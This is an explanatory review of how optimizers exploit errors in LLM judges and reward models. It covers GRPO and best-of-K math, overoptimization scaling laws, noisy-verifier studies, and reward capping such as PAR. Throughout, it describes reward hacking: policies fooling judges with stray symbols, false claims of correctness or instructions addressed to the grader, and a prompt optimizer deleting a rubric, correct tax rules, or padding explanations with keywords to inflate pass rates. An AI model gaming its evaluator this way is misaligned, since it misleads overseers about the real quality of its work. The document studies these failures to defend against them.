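# Limiting the damage an LLM judge's errors can do to an optimizer

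## What does it mean for an LLM judge to have the final say over an optimizer?

An LLM judge is a language model, or a reward model trained on human ratings, whose score or verdict is used as a measure of an output's quality. Developers use one where no exact test exists, for instance to decide whether a contract review found the right clauses or whether an explanation makes sense. An optimizer is any process that proposes changes to a system and keeps those that score best. The judge has the final say when its verdict alone decides what the optimizer keeps. The judge should measure true quality, which researchers estimate with human ratings, exact answers or a stronger judge that takes no part in the optimization. When the judge errs, its score differs from true quality. Raising the score through those errors, without improving true quality, is called reward hacking.

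Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes how this went wrong in an early prototype. A language model rated codebases from 1 to 5 on qualities such as readability and robustness. Its ratings differed from reference scores for the same codebases by an average of 0.96 (the mean absolute error). A second model, the optimizer, rewrote the judge's instructions, ran the judge again and kept whichever version reduced the error. One rewrite replaced the entire scoring rubric with a placeholder string. Without a rubric, the judge returned prose that lacked the rating fields, and the surrounding program filled in a 3 for every quality instead of reporting a failure. The error fell to 0.92, so the selection step kept the prompt without a rubric.

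A program that always returns 3 has an error equal to the average distance of the reference scores from 3. So the original judge, with its scattered 4s and 5s, had been doing slightly worse than a program that gives every candidate a 3 without reading the code. Every component behaved as specified. The fault was in the error-handling code around the judge, not in the judge's opinions, but the optimizer received only a number, which didn't distinguish between the two. A rule that fails any candidate with missing ratings would have stopped the promotion. Wahi is inconsistent about what did stop it. One passage credits a human audit alone, while a table counts the incident among the rejections made by automatic gates.

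The paper is a field report, not a controlled study. Wahi, its only author, ran prompt-optimization loops in production over several months of 2026, on ten evaluation suites of 9 to 100 cases. Nine suites cover legal and commercial documents, and the tenth covers code quality. All the models belong to one proprietary family, so readers cannot tell which faults are specific to that family and which are common to LLM judges in general. Pass rates come from single runs. Wahi says a repeat usually moved a result by at most one case, but in a suite of nine, one case is 11 percentage points. The systems run on internal infrastructure with no public artifact, so outsiders cannot reproduce the numbers. Senior engineers provided the code-quality reference scores for only 15 of the 54 directories, and a model tuned to come within 0.3 points of them on average scored the other 39. The report is good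 evidence that such failures happen in working systems, but it gives little indication of how often they happen.

### Three kinds of loop

In reinforcement learning, the policy (the model being trained, viewed as a distribution over outputs) writes answers, the judge scores them, and an update changes the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. The size of the change depends on the advantage, which is how much better an answer scored than expected. In language-model training, proximal policy optimization (PPO), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), estimates the expected score with a critic, a second network that predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. PPO also clips its objective, so once an update has moved a token's probability outside a narrow band around its old value (0.8 to 1.2 times, for example), moving it further in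 the favored direction no longer increases the objective.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does without the critic, which is typically as large as the policy itself, as *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) notes. It samples a group of G answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the rest of the group. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the advantage of answer i as

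$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

where r_i is that answer's reward, r̄ is the average reward in the group and s is the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose the policy writes eight wrong answers to a hard problem and the judge mistakenly accepts one. With a reward of 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, GRPO gives the accepted answer an advantage of about 2.5 and each of the others about −0.35. If the judge had accepted six of the eight, each accepted answer would have got only about 0.54. GRPO therefore pushes harder toward an accepted answer when fewer answers in the group are accepted, whether or not the judge was right. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small model in groups of eight with a judge's verdict as the only reward. One of their judges accepted a lone "{" as the correct answer to 63% of the mathematics problems in an audit.

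In best-of-K selection, the model writes K answers to a prompt, the judge scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. This doesn't change the model's weights, so nothing carries over to the next prompt.

Automatic prompt search also leaves the weights alone and rewrites the instructions. *What Should the Reflector See?* (2026) lists several variants, including OPRO, which shows a language model earlier prompts with their scores and asks for a better one, and ProTeGi, which has the model criticize a prompt based on the examples it gets wrong. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) runs a candidate prompt on a small batch of tasks and gives the transcripts, scores and written feedback to a language model, which drafts a revision. If the revision scores better on the batch, it joins a pool of candidates and is scored on a larger validation set. When the budget runs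 out, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average score on that set. The scoring function can be an exact match with a known answer, but if it is an LLM judge, the judge's scores determine which prompts survive. Prompt search is popular partly because it needs few trial runs. GEPA beat GRPO by 6% on average over six tasks, with up to 35 times fewer runs. Wahi's loops are also a form of prompt search.

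### How far an optimizer has moved

The standard measure of how far an optimized policy has moved from its starting point is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a policy π and a starting policy π₀ it is

$$\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The distance between the old and new policies is the average, over outputs the new policy writes, of the logarithm of the ratio of each output's new probability to its old one. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and two identical policies are 0 nats apart. If a policy used an opening phrase in 1% of its answers before training and uses it in half of them afterward, with everything else unchanged, it has moved about 1.6 nats.

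Best-of-K limits this distance. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) cites the result that the divergence is at most log K − (K−1)/K, or 1.84 nats for 16 samples and 5.91 for a thousand. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, so trainers often subtract a KL penalty from the reward, equal to a coefficient β times the divergence from the starting policy. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) used one to keep the trained model from drifting too far. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, applied the penalty at every token with the stated aim of mitigating over-optimization of the reward model.

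The penalty discourages the policy from moving far, but a large enough reward can outweigh it. PPO's clipping can't replace the penalty, because it restrains each update separately and many small updates can add up to a large move. Not everyone uses the penalty; Lyu and colleagues, for example, trained without it.

### A wrong number and a wrong direction

If a team uses a judge only once, such as to compare two finished systems, an error by the judge produces one wrong number. Wahi argues that when the same judge is the objective of an optimization loop, its error sends the loop in the wrong direction, step after step.

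A decomposition in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the difference more exact. It writes the judge's score as the true reward, plus a bias term B that depends on features of the answer such as its length or its flattery, plus random noise. In a one-off average over many answers the noise mostly cancels and the bias shifts the result by some amount, which the team can estimate from a sample of human labels and subtract. Under optimization that correction goes stale, because the optimizer changes the answers and B changes with them. The paper defines reward hacking accordingly, as a rise in the expected value of B while optimization proceeds. (Noise is not harmless either, since a process that keeps only the top score will sometimes keep a lucky one.)

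One of Wahi's compliance cases shows how a single error can misdirect an optimizer. A data pipeline had flipped a label, marking an agreement without mandatory tax clauses as compliant. The agent under test correctly flagged the omission, but the judge applied the label and marked the agent wrong. In a one-off evaluation, the error would have affected only that case. Here, the optimizer treated the correct warning as a fault and deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt.

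Lambert distinguishes over-optimization from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but worse on new examples of the same task, so a team can detect overfitting by testing on new examples. That test can miss over-optimization if the same judge does the scoring, because an over-optimized model has become better at getting high scores from that judge.

### Reducing the errors or limiting their cost

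The more common response is to reduce the judge's errors. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) observes that earlier work on rubric-based rewards concentrated on improving the rubric or strengthening the single judge. *PromptOps* (2026) makes this repair ongoing. Its system stores the judge's evaluations with reference feedback, and a controller monitors that history and decides when to start searching for a better judge prompt. A better judge improves every verdict, including those on matters no fixed rule can check. It also gives the optimizer a real target, which guardrails do not. With flawless guardrails but a judge that can't recognize quality, a loop would avoid some disasters without improving anything.

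The alternative accepts that the judge will make some errors and limits the damage each can do. It relies on mechanical guardrails, which are rules fixed in code or arithmetic that no argument can change. For example, *AgentTune* (2026), a training system for tool-using agents, caps an answer's score at 0.2 out of 1 if the answer shares no vocabulary with the documents the agent retrieved, however highly the judge rated it. The rule works without any diagnosis of why the judge erred, but an invented answer that contains a few words from the documents escapes the cap.

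The main argument for limiting the damage from a judge's errors is that an optimizer does not sample those errors at random, so a low average error rate may offer little protection. Lyu and colleagues compared two related judges with accuracies of 0.979 and 0.933. On hard problems, training exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one. The more accurate judge happened to accept a lone "{" far more often. The experimenters had deliberately taught the starting policy to produce such strings occasionally, so the result is little evidence of how often this happens in ordinary training. It is also really an objection to using average accuracy to evaluate judges, since a judge that rejected "{" would have prevented this exploit.

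Accuracy alone does not make a reward useful for training. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) tracks how often a judge gives every answer in a GRPO group the same reward. When this happens, all the advantages in the group are zero, so the policy learns nothing from it even if every score is right.

A team can do both, and the disagreement is over which to rely on. Wahi, whose own attempts to improve a judge by rewriting its rubric stalled, wants the judge's verdicts treated as advice rather than as final decisions. In his system, a language model called the Teacher reviews each proposed change to a prompt. The system applies the change only if it passes both the mechanical checks and the Teacher's review, so the Teacher cannot overrule a mechanical rejection. The system then reruns the training cases and keeps the change only if the pass rate has not fallen.

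This prevents the Teacher from admitting a change alone, but the Teacher can still reject good changes, so the protection covers only one kind of mistake. The last step has a larger gap. For the two contract suites with free-form output, including the 100-case suite that is the largest in the report, a separate LLM judge decides whether each case passes and therefore determines the pass rate. A change that satisfies the mechanical checks and the Teacher, and then fools this second judge, will stay.

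### Two meanings of "bound"

Writers on both sides claim to "bound" a judge's errors, but they can mean quite different things. One meaning is a proved limit under stated assumptions. The ceiling on best-of-K, for example, holds for any judge, however bad, provided that the K answers are independent draws from the starting policy. It limits distance from that policy, but doesn't by itself limit how much quality may be lost in moving that far.

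*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) proves an upper limit on the rate at which a judge misses attacks. The judge screens inputs, and the goal is to find the prompt that lets through the most harmless traffic while missing no more than a chosen share α of attacks. One of the paper's procedures builds a fixed pool of prompts from training data, computes an upper confidence limit on each prompt's missed-attack rate from held-out cases, and chooses only among prompts whose limit falls below α. The limits have to hold for all candidates at once, which makes them looser. By a textbook binomial calculation, a single prompt that misses none of 300 attacks has, with 95% confidence, a true miss rate below about 1%. If that prompt was chosen from twenty, a simple correction for the extra chances of a lucky result raises the figure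 to about 2%. The guarantee also assumes that future attacks resemble the held-out ones and that the held-out labels are right.

The other meaning is containment observed in practice. Wahi writes that the surrounding layers bound the Teacher's unreliability, meaning that the Teacher cannot approve changes that the mechanical checks reject and cannot see the cases that the system withholds. His logs record bad changes that the system rejected or rolled back. But neither these restrictions nor the logs measure how likely a bad change is to pass every check, or how much harm it would do if it did.

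## How does a small error in the judge become a large loss?

Suppose a policy writes K answers to one prompt and the system keeps the answer with the highest score. The judge's score for answer k is

$$r_k = q_k + b + e_k$$

Here q_k is the true quality of answer k, and the offset b is an amount the judge adds to the score of every answer to this prompt. The error e_k is specific to answer k and averages zero over the answers the policy would write. If all K answers are equally good, the system keeps the one the judge overrates most. If they differ in quality, both quality and overrating help an answer win, so the typical winner is somewhat good and somewhat overrated.

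If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, with variances of 1 and 0.25, error makes up a fifth of the variance in the scores and, on average, a fifth of the winner's lead over the average answer. With 16 answers, that lead is about 1.97, of which 0.39 is error. The average error of an answer picked at random would be zero, so the overstatement comes from selecting the answer with the highest score.

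### The limit for a single judge

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove limits on overstatement and regret for panels of judges, and the limits for a single judge follow as the simplest case. The proof assumes that the errors are sub-Gaussian with parameter v, which means that for every number λ

$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\lambda e_k}\right] \le e^{\lambda^2 v/2}$$

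Roughly, large errors must be as rare as under a normal distribution with variance v. If the errors are normal, v is their variance.

The overstatement of the selected answer is b plus that answer's error, and its error can't exceed the largest of the K errors. So it is enough to limit the largest error. For any positive λ,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_k e_k\right] \le \frac{1}{\lambda}\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\lambda \max_k e_k}\right] \le \frac{1}{\lambda}\log \sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\lambda e_k}\right] \le \frac{\log K}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda v}{2}$$

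The first step is Jensen's inequality, by which the log of an average is at least the average of the logs. The second replaces the largest of K positive terms with the sum of all of them, and the third applies the sub-Gaussian condition to each term. Setting λ to √(2 log K / v) makes the right-hand side as small as possible, and the result is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{overstatement}] \le b + \sqrt{2v\log K}$$

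The limit on regret follows from the fact that the winner (w) scored at least as high as the best answer (*). So q_w + b + e_w ≥ q_* + b + e_*, and rearranging gives q_* − q_w ≤ e_w − e_*. The quality lost is therefore at most the gap between the largest and the smallest error. The smallest error obeys the same limit with its sign reversed, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{regret}] \le 2\sqrt{2v\log K}$$

For v = 0.25, which for normal errors is a standard deviation of half a point, the limit on overstatement (leaving out b) is about 1.18 at K = 16 and 1.86 at K = 1024. The limits on regret are 2.35 and 3.72. Both are zero at K = 1, where a team scores one answer and selects nothing. Increasing the number of candidates 64-fold raises the limits by only 58%, but on a scale from 1 to 5, a regret limit of 3.72 allows the loss of nearly the whole range.

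The actual loss is usually much smaller than the limit. In the normal example above, the average regret is about 0.19 with 16 answers and 0.34 with 1,024. Afrin and Shihab simulated 120 combinations of panel size, error correlation and K with normal errors, and average regret never exceeded 12% of its limit. The limit is loose because it must hold for every arrangement of qualities, including one in which the judge badly underrates the best answer.

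Errors of this size cause little loss as long as they meet the theorem's conditions, and large losses come from errors that don't. Heavy-tailed errors break the conditions because very large mistakes are much more common than the sub-Gaussian condition allows. The optimizer can also break them by changing which answers the judge scores. The limits still hold for a search that reacts to earlier scores, but only if the next answer's error is still centered on zero with the same v, given all earlier answers and scores. A policy that has learned to write more of the answers the judge overrates violates that condition. Afrin and Shihab say that their result does not cover such training.

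### Errors that cancel

The offset b dropped out of the regret calculation because it appeared on both sides. A judge that scores every answer to a prompt one point too high picks the same winner as it would without the extra point. GRPO also removes a common offset when it subtracts the group's average reward. The offset does matter if the system compares scores with a fixed pass mark or across prompts.

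A judge's leniency can mislead an optimizer when it favors some code over other code. Wahi describes a judge that gave 4 out of 5 for robustness to a service that kept allocating memory in a loop and never released it. The judge praised the code as idiomatic, while the human expert gave it 1. Adding three points to every codebase would not have changed the ranking, but this judge was generous to code that looked tidy, so an optimizer could raise the score by tidying the code without fixing the leak.

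A judge's correlation with human labels over a whole dataset can badly overstate its value for choosing among answers to the same prompt, so a high correlation is not enough reason to trust it. Afrin and Shihab cite an audit of best-of-4 selection on 5,000 prompts where this happened. Much of the agreement came from differences between prompts, which don't affect the choice.

### Rising scores and falling quality

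In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurement of what happens when optimization continues. They needed far more quality labels than they could buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its score, the gold score, as true quality. They trained smaller judges, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the large model's choices between pairs of answers. They then optimized against these judges using best-of-K selection and reinforcement learning with PPO.

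The small judge's score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-K}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

where α and β depend on the judge and on the optimization method. According to the first formula, quality peaks at d = α/2β and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data with up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it correctly predicted an experiment with 60,000. Larger judges had a smaller β, so quality peaked later and higher. A policy of 6 billion parameters gained less from the optimization than one of 1.2 billion, but its quality peaked at almost the same distance. They tried only these two policy sizes.

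If the judge's errors were independent, well-behaved noise, as in the normal example, quality would always rise with the score, though by less than the score. Such noise therefore cannot explain the fall in quality. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the judge was trained on. For instance, a judge might learn that longer answers are better because that held in its training data, and keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

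*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later extended the result to algorithms that train a policy on preference data without a separate reward model. It measured quality by win rates judged by GPT-4 and found that the reinforcement-learning formula fits these algorithms too. Correcting for length during training did not remove the decline and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) objects that earlier research often took the judge as given. Its model has one budget for how far the policy moves and another for the preference data behind the judge.

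The 2022 experiment has a limit that these extensions don't remove. Its gold judge came from the same model family as the small judges, so an error they shared would have been measured as quality. Gao and colleagues also warned that their formulas might fail for policies that can deliberately manipulate a judge.

### How much random error training tolerates

Many recent training runs use a judge that only accepts or rejects. Such a judge can err by accepting a wrong answer (a false positive) or rejecting a right one (a false negative). *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right, and systematic if the probability also depends on another feature of the question or answer, such as the format or a keyword. A policy can't learn to cause random errors, because nothing it writes makes them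 more likely.

With purely random errors, one number decides whether training works. A judge accepts right answers at the true-positive rate and wrong answers at the false-positive rate, and the difference between the two is Youden's index J. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyze a simplified version of GRPO, without clipping or a KL penalty, in which the probability p of a wrong answer changes as

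$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Here η is the learning rate and σ(p) is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except J is positive, so wrong answers die out if J is above zero and take over if it is below zero. When J is above zero, noise only slows the process. In the paper's experiments, a model with 3 billion parameters trained on Python problems improved when J was positive and got worse when it was negative, as predicted.

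By this standard, even a poor judge is good enough. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats the two error rates separately. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that one LLM judge in those experiments accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to mathematics problems and rejected 16.2% of right ones. That makes J, which is 1 minus both error rates, about 0.50. A team that knows both rates can correct for random error on average by subtracting the false-positive rate from each verdict and dividing by J, although the correction gets noisier as J shrinks.

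Actual training runs tolerate a good deal of random error, within limits. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on short programming problems and deliberately corrupted the test results. The main experiment flipped every result in a group of answers together, with probability p. This reverses the sign of every advantage in the group, so the expected advantage is (1 − 2p) times the clean one. At p = 0.3, it still has the right sign and 40% of its clean size. The average reward late in training stayed within 1 percentage point of the clean runs up to 20% noise, was 2 points lower at 30%, and fell sharply at 40% and above. The confidence intervals are wide, and at 20% noise the data are compatible with a loss of 2.9 points.

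Flipping individual answers or tests did more damage. At a rate of 10%, it lowered the same model's best reward from 0.900 to 0.864 or 0.854, depending on what was flipped, with two runs each. Plesner and colleagues attribute the difference to the way GRPO normalizes each group. They also drew new noise each time a problem came up, so the experiment did not test a judge that makes the same mistake every time.

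Other results cited by Gupta and Joshi are less reassuring. In one experiment, a Qwen model learned mathematics almost as well with 40% of questions flipped as with none (72.0% against 75.9% on a standard test), while a Llama model of similar size collapsed at 30%. In another, with a fixed training budget and a KL penalty, independent flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending largely on the model. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model. Yet entirely random rewards raised one Qwen model's score on the same mathematics test by 21.4 points, against 29.1 for correct rewards. Researchers disagree about why, but one explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Some of the apparent tolerance for noise may therefore be specific to Qwen models rather than a general property of reinforcement learning.

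*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) questions the tolerance more directly. Its noisy labels are wrong answers produced by the model, rechecked to remove any that were actually right. According to Gupta and Joshi, these labels lowered scores by an average of 1.5 points over five mathematics benchmarks when they made up 10% of the data, and by 9.8 points when they made up all of it. A stored wrong label gives the same wrong verdict every time the problem comes up, so the errors don't cancel.

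### Errors that a policy can learn to cause

Systematic false positives can do far more harm than random ones, because the error rate can grow during training. Suppose 1% of a policy's wrong answers follow some pattern that the judge accepts 90% of the time, and the judge rejects all the other wrong answers. The false-positive rate is 0.9%, which looks excellent. If training teaches the policy to use the pattern in every answer, the same judge's false-positive rate rises to 90%.

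Egashira and colleagues produced this effect under controlled conditions. They trained two models to add decimal numbers, using an exact checker with deliberate faults. Random errors at moderate rates delayed learning but didn't much affect the final result. A fault that rejected right answers in a certain format had the same effect, since the policy learned to avoid that format. Then they made the checker accept any answer that contained a chosen word.

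When the word was a polite opening, the policy began its answers with it and mostly kept doing correct arithmetic. But it now got the full reward whether or not the answer was right, so it stopped improving, and accuracy leveled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker. When the word was the name of a programming language, the policy learned to write code and make up its output, and accuracy fell to 0.6%. The two faults were of the same kind, but only the second led to a habit that interfered with solving the problem.

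A judge with a lower error rate can do more damage. A judge that accepted answers close to the truth on either side led to a plateau, while one that accepted near misses asymmetrically, and so made strictly fewer errors, could lead to collapse.

These faults were artificial, but policies also exploit faults in real judges. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which 94% of a policy's outputs became an opening phrase with no answer after it, because the judge accepted it. Against another judge, 5 of 10 runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers and usually within about 170 steps. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of a judge's errors matters more than their rate.

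### Which error the policy finds first

A judge may have many such faults, and a team would like to know which one a policy will exploit. Lyu and colleagues propose a simple predictor. A policy can be rewarded for a pattern only if it produces the pattern and the judge accepts it. They therefore multiply the two rates and the number of answers per training step, and call the result the pattern's exposure:

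$$\text{exposure} = N \times \text{(share of answers with the pattern)} \times \text{(false-positive rate)}$$

In the experiments, N was 256. In one run, one pattern made up 2.13% of the policy's answers and the judge accepted it 61% of the time, so its exposure was 3.33 rewarded answers per step. The judge accepted another pattern 90% of the time, but that pattern made up only 0.59% of the answers, so its exposure was 1.35. The policy exploited the first pattern.

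The study covers 14 patterns known to fool judges, including stray symbols, random characters, unsupported claims that the answer is correct, and instructions addressed to the grader. Lyu and colleagues measured how often each of seven judges accepted each pattern on 471 mathematics problems. The policy, which had 1.5 billion parameters, produced the patterns on its own in only 19 of 174,760 answers, about one-seventieth of the lowest exposure at which exploitation ever began.

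The experimenters therefore planted the patterns before reinforcement learning by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with about a quarter replaced by the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and they rotated these shares across three starting policies so that every pattern had each share once. Then they ran GRPO 36 times for 300 steps each. Three of these runs were controls without planted patterns, and none of the three led to exploitation.

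A pattern counted as exploited when wrong answers that used it, and that the judge accepted, rose by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive evaluations. This happened in 12 of the 36 runs. The first pattern exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest false-positive rate in only 6. In 5 of the 12, it was neither the pattern the judge accepted most often nor the one the policy produced most often.

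Ten further runs tested predictions that Lyu and colleagues had recorded before training. Six used only two planted patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. These patterns were chosen so that exposure and one of the simpler predictors gave different predictions. The other four runs used a fixed rule to reject one pattern, as a developer might do after finding a loophole.

| Predictor | Main runs with exploitation (12) | Two planted patterns (6) | One pattern blocked (4) |
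|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Frequency in the policy's answers alone | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The false-positive rate is more useful than these counts suggest. Lyu and colleagues also tested how well each measure separates exploited from unexploited patterns, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Exposure scored 0.974 and the false-positive rate 0.937, so a team that knows only its judge's false-positive rate can still separate the two well. The judge's overall accuracy scored 0.379, which is worse than chance.

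Exposure also explains why training exploited the more accurate of the two related judges more often. The less accurate judge accepted a lone punctuation mark on only 13% of problems, about a fifth as often as the more accurate one. In the main runs, training never exploited a pattern with an exposure below 1.92. The less accurate judge's highest exposure passed that level in only one run, which was also the only run where training exploited it. The accuracy test used ordinary answers from the policy, where these patterns hardly ever occur, so accepting them had little effect on a judge's measured accuracy.

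Blocking one pattern did little to delay exploitation. In the two runs where the rule blocked the pattern the policy had originally settled on, the policy settled on another, and exploitation began only 10 and 20 steps later. In the other two, the rule blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often, and the policy settled on the original one again. The one wrong prediction was for a pattern that the judge accepted 30% of the time, when it was already accepting 26% of all answers. Producing that pattern raised the chance of acceptance only slightly, so training did little to reinforce it.

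Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the untrained policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. It began in 12 of the 21 runs on hard problems with planted patterns and in none of the 12 runs on easy ones. On hard problems, where the judges accept fewer answers, GRPO gives an accepted exploit about 2.6 times the advantage it would get on easy problems. The hard and easy problems also came from different mixes of sources, which could explain some of the difference in exploitation.

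The experimenters planted the patterns, so the study is good evidence only about which loophole comes to dominate once a policy produces several. It also tested only one small policy on mathematics problems with integer answers, and a larger model might find patterns outside the 14.

### Two cases from production

Wahi's prompt-optimization loops went wrong in both of these ways, through an error that repeated and through one that the optimizer learned to cause. The repeated error was the flipped label that led an optimizer to delete correct tax rules from an agent's prompt. The data pipeline had marked the clause as compliant because a particular string was missing from the record's metadata, even though the reviewer's written comment described a violation. Every evaluation of that case therefore gave the same wrong verdict. Prompt search also made the error more harmful than it would have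 been in a large training set. The optimizer edits general instructions in response to failed cases, so one bad label changed how the agent would treat every later contract.

The other case involved no wrong labels. A judge compared the agent's explanation of each problem with a human reviewer's and gave a lot of weight to certain keywords. The optimizer rewrote the agent's prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed preamble full of those keywords. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the agent's precision in finding actual defects did not change.

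Wahi concludes that optimization exploits a judge's errors instead of averaging them out. That describes these two cases, but it is too general, since the experiments with random noise show that training can average out much of the error when it is drawn afresh each time. The exact size of the keyword effect is doubtful, because the compliance suites that use this judge have at most 19 cases each, and no single number of cases up to 19 can produce both 23.1% and 80.0%. Unless the figures pool several suites, the number of cases scored must have changed between the two measurements.

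## Does capping the reward limit the damage?

Capping the reward is the simplest way to limit how much an optimizer gains from one of the judge's errors. Suppose a reward model gives ordinary answers scores between −2 and 3, but gives 40 to an incoherent answer full of technical terms. Without a cap, that one answer can dominate an update. If the training code lowers every score above 5 to 5, the incoherent answer earns no more than an excellent one would. (A capping rule in the judge's own instructions is less secure, because the judge may fail to apply it.)

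### Forms of cap

The fixed ceiling in this example replaces the judge's score r with min(r, c), where c is a constant the developer chooses before training. A running clip tracks the mean μ and standard deviation s of the scores, raising any score below μ − s to μ − s and lowering any score above μ + s to μ + s. Min-max rescaling subtracts the lowest score so far and divides by the difference between the highest and lowest scores so far, so rewards run from 0 to 1.

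Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, propose a smooth curve in place of a hard limit. In their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), the starting model writes M reference answers to the same prompt and the judge scores those too. The reward is

$$r_{\text{PAR}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma\left(r - r_{\text{ref}}^{m}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

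where r_ref^m is the score of reference answer m. With one reference answer, a new answer that scores the same earns 0.5. An answer one point better earns 0.73, and answers four and eight points better earn 0.98 and 0.9997. The first extra point therefore pays 0.23, while going from four points to eight pays less than 0.02. Developers usually train a reward model so that this sigmoid of a score difference gives the probability that people prefer one answer to another. PAR's reward is thus the judge's own estimate of how likely people are to prefer the new answer to the reference.

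### The PAR study

Fu and colleagues compared these methods on Gemma2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model. They trained a reward model on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of paired answers, and it picked the better answer in about 70% of test pairs. They then used PPO to train the policy against this reward model for one pass through about 33,000 prompts. DeepSeek-V3 compared each trained policy's answers with the starting model's on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of instruction-following prompts, and graded answers from 0 to 10 on a second benchmark, MT-Bench. The win rates below adjust for answer length, and 50% means no change from the starting model.

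| Reward | Length-controlled win rate | Average length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no reinforcement learning | 50.0% | 899 | 4.56 |
| Unshaped score | 0.1% | 2,008 | 1.93 |
| Running clip | 0.0% | 3,096 | 1.26 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 1,556 | 4.82 |
| Min-max | 67.0% | 1,159 | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 | 5.06 |

Training on the unshaped score ruined the policy. When asked for slides on chip design in aerospace, the policy produced a meaningless string of technical and cosmic vocabulary. For comparison, averaging the weights of several reward models, without any cap, gave a win rate of 60.7%.

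Fu and colleagues attribute much of the instability to PPO's critic. Very large rewards are hard for the critic to predict, so its errors grow, and those errors distort the advantages and cause overly large updates. This may explain why the log-sigmoid did worse than PAR. The log-sigmoid reward is the logarithm of σ(r − r₀), where r₀ is the 85th percentile of a normal curve fitted to the reference scores. It has an upper limit of zero but no lower limit, so an answer ten points below r₀ gets a reward of about −10.

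Fu and colleagues tested the fixed ceiling, which is not in the table, in a separate experiment over two epochs. Lower ceilings reduced the judge's score and raised the win rate. The running clip probably failed because its limits move with the mean and standard deviation of the scores. If both are 1, the maximum reward is 2. If the policy then learns a trick that raises the mean to 10 and the standard deviation stays at 1, the maximum rises to 11. A fixed ceiling of 5 doesn't move, so once the policy's answers reach it, better tricks don't increase the reward. Fu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

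Min-max rescaling also has moving limits, but its range only widens, so each extra point adds less to the reward as the highest score rises. This seems to have delayed the damage without preventing it. When Fu and colleagues trained for a second epoch, the win rate fell under min-max rescaling but held steady under PAR.

The gap between 0.1% and 70.8% exaggerates what a team would gain from PAR, because the table compares policies after a full epoch, when the unshaped run had already collapsed. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR did little to improve a run's best checkpoint. A team that measured true quality often enough to stop in time could get much of the same benefit without PAR, whose main advantage is that it matters less exactly when training stops. The unshaped run also had a weak KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.005. In a separate test, raising the coefficient from 0.01 to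 0.1 improved the win rate without any cap.

The result extends to some other models. On a second dataset, with GPT-5-nano as the evaluator, unshaped PPO collapsed on Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B, while PAR remained stable on both. On Qwen3-4B-Base, neither version collapsed, and PAR made little difference. Two authors also rated 200 comparisons from a PAR run and found win rates of 70.0% and 71.5%, close to GPT-5-nano's 68.5%. They did not rate the other methods.

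### A fooled judge can still pay the maximum

If rewards run from 0 to 1, an error can't produce a reward above 1. But a policy that has learned to fool the judge completely on every prompt will still get the maximum every time, however bad its answers are. The yes-or-no verdicts in the experiments by Lyu and colleagues inherently capped the reward at 1, but this did not prevent exploitation.

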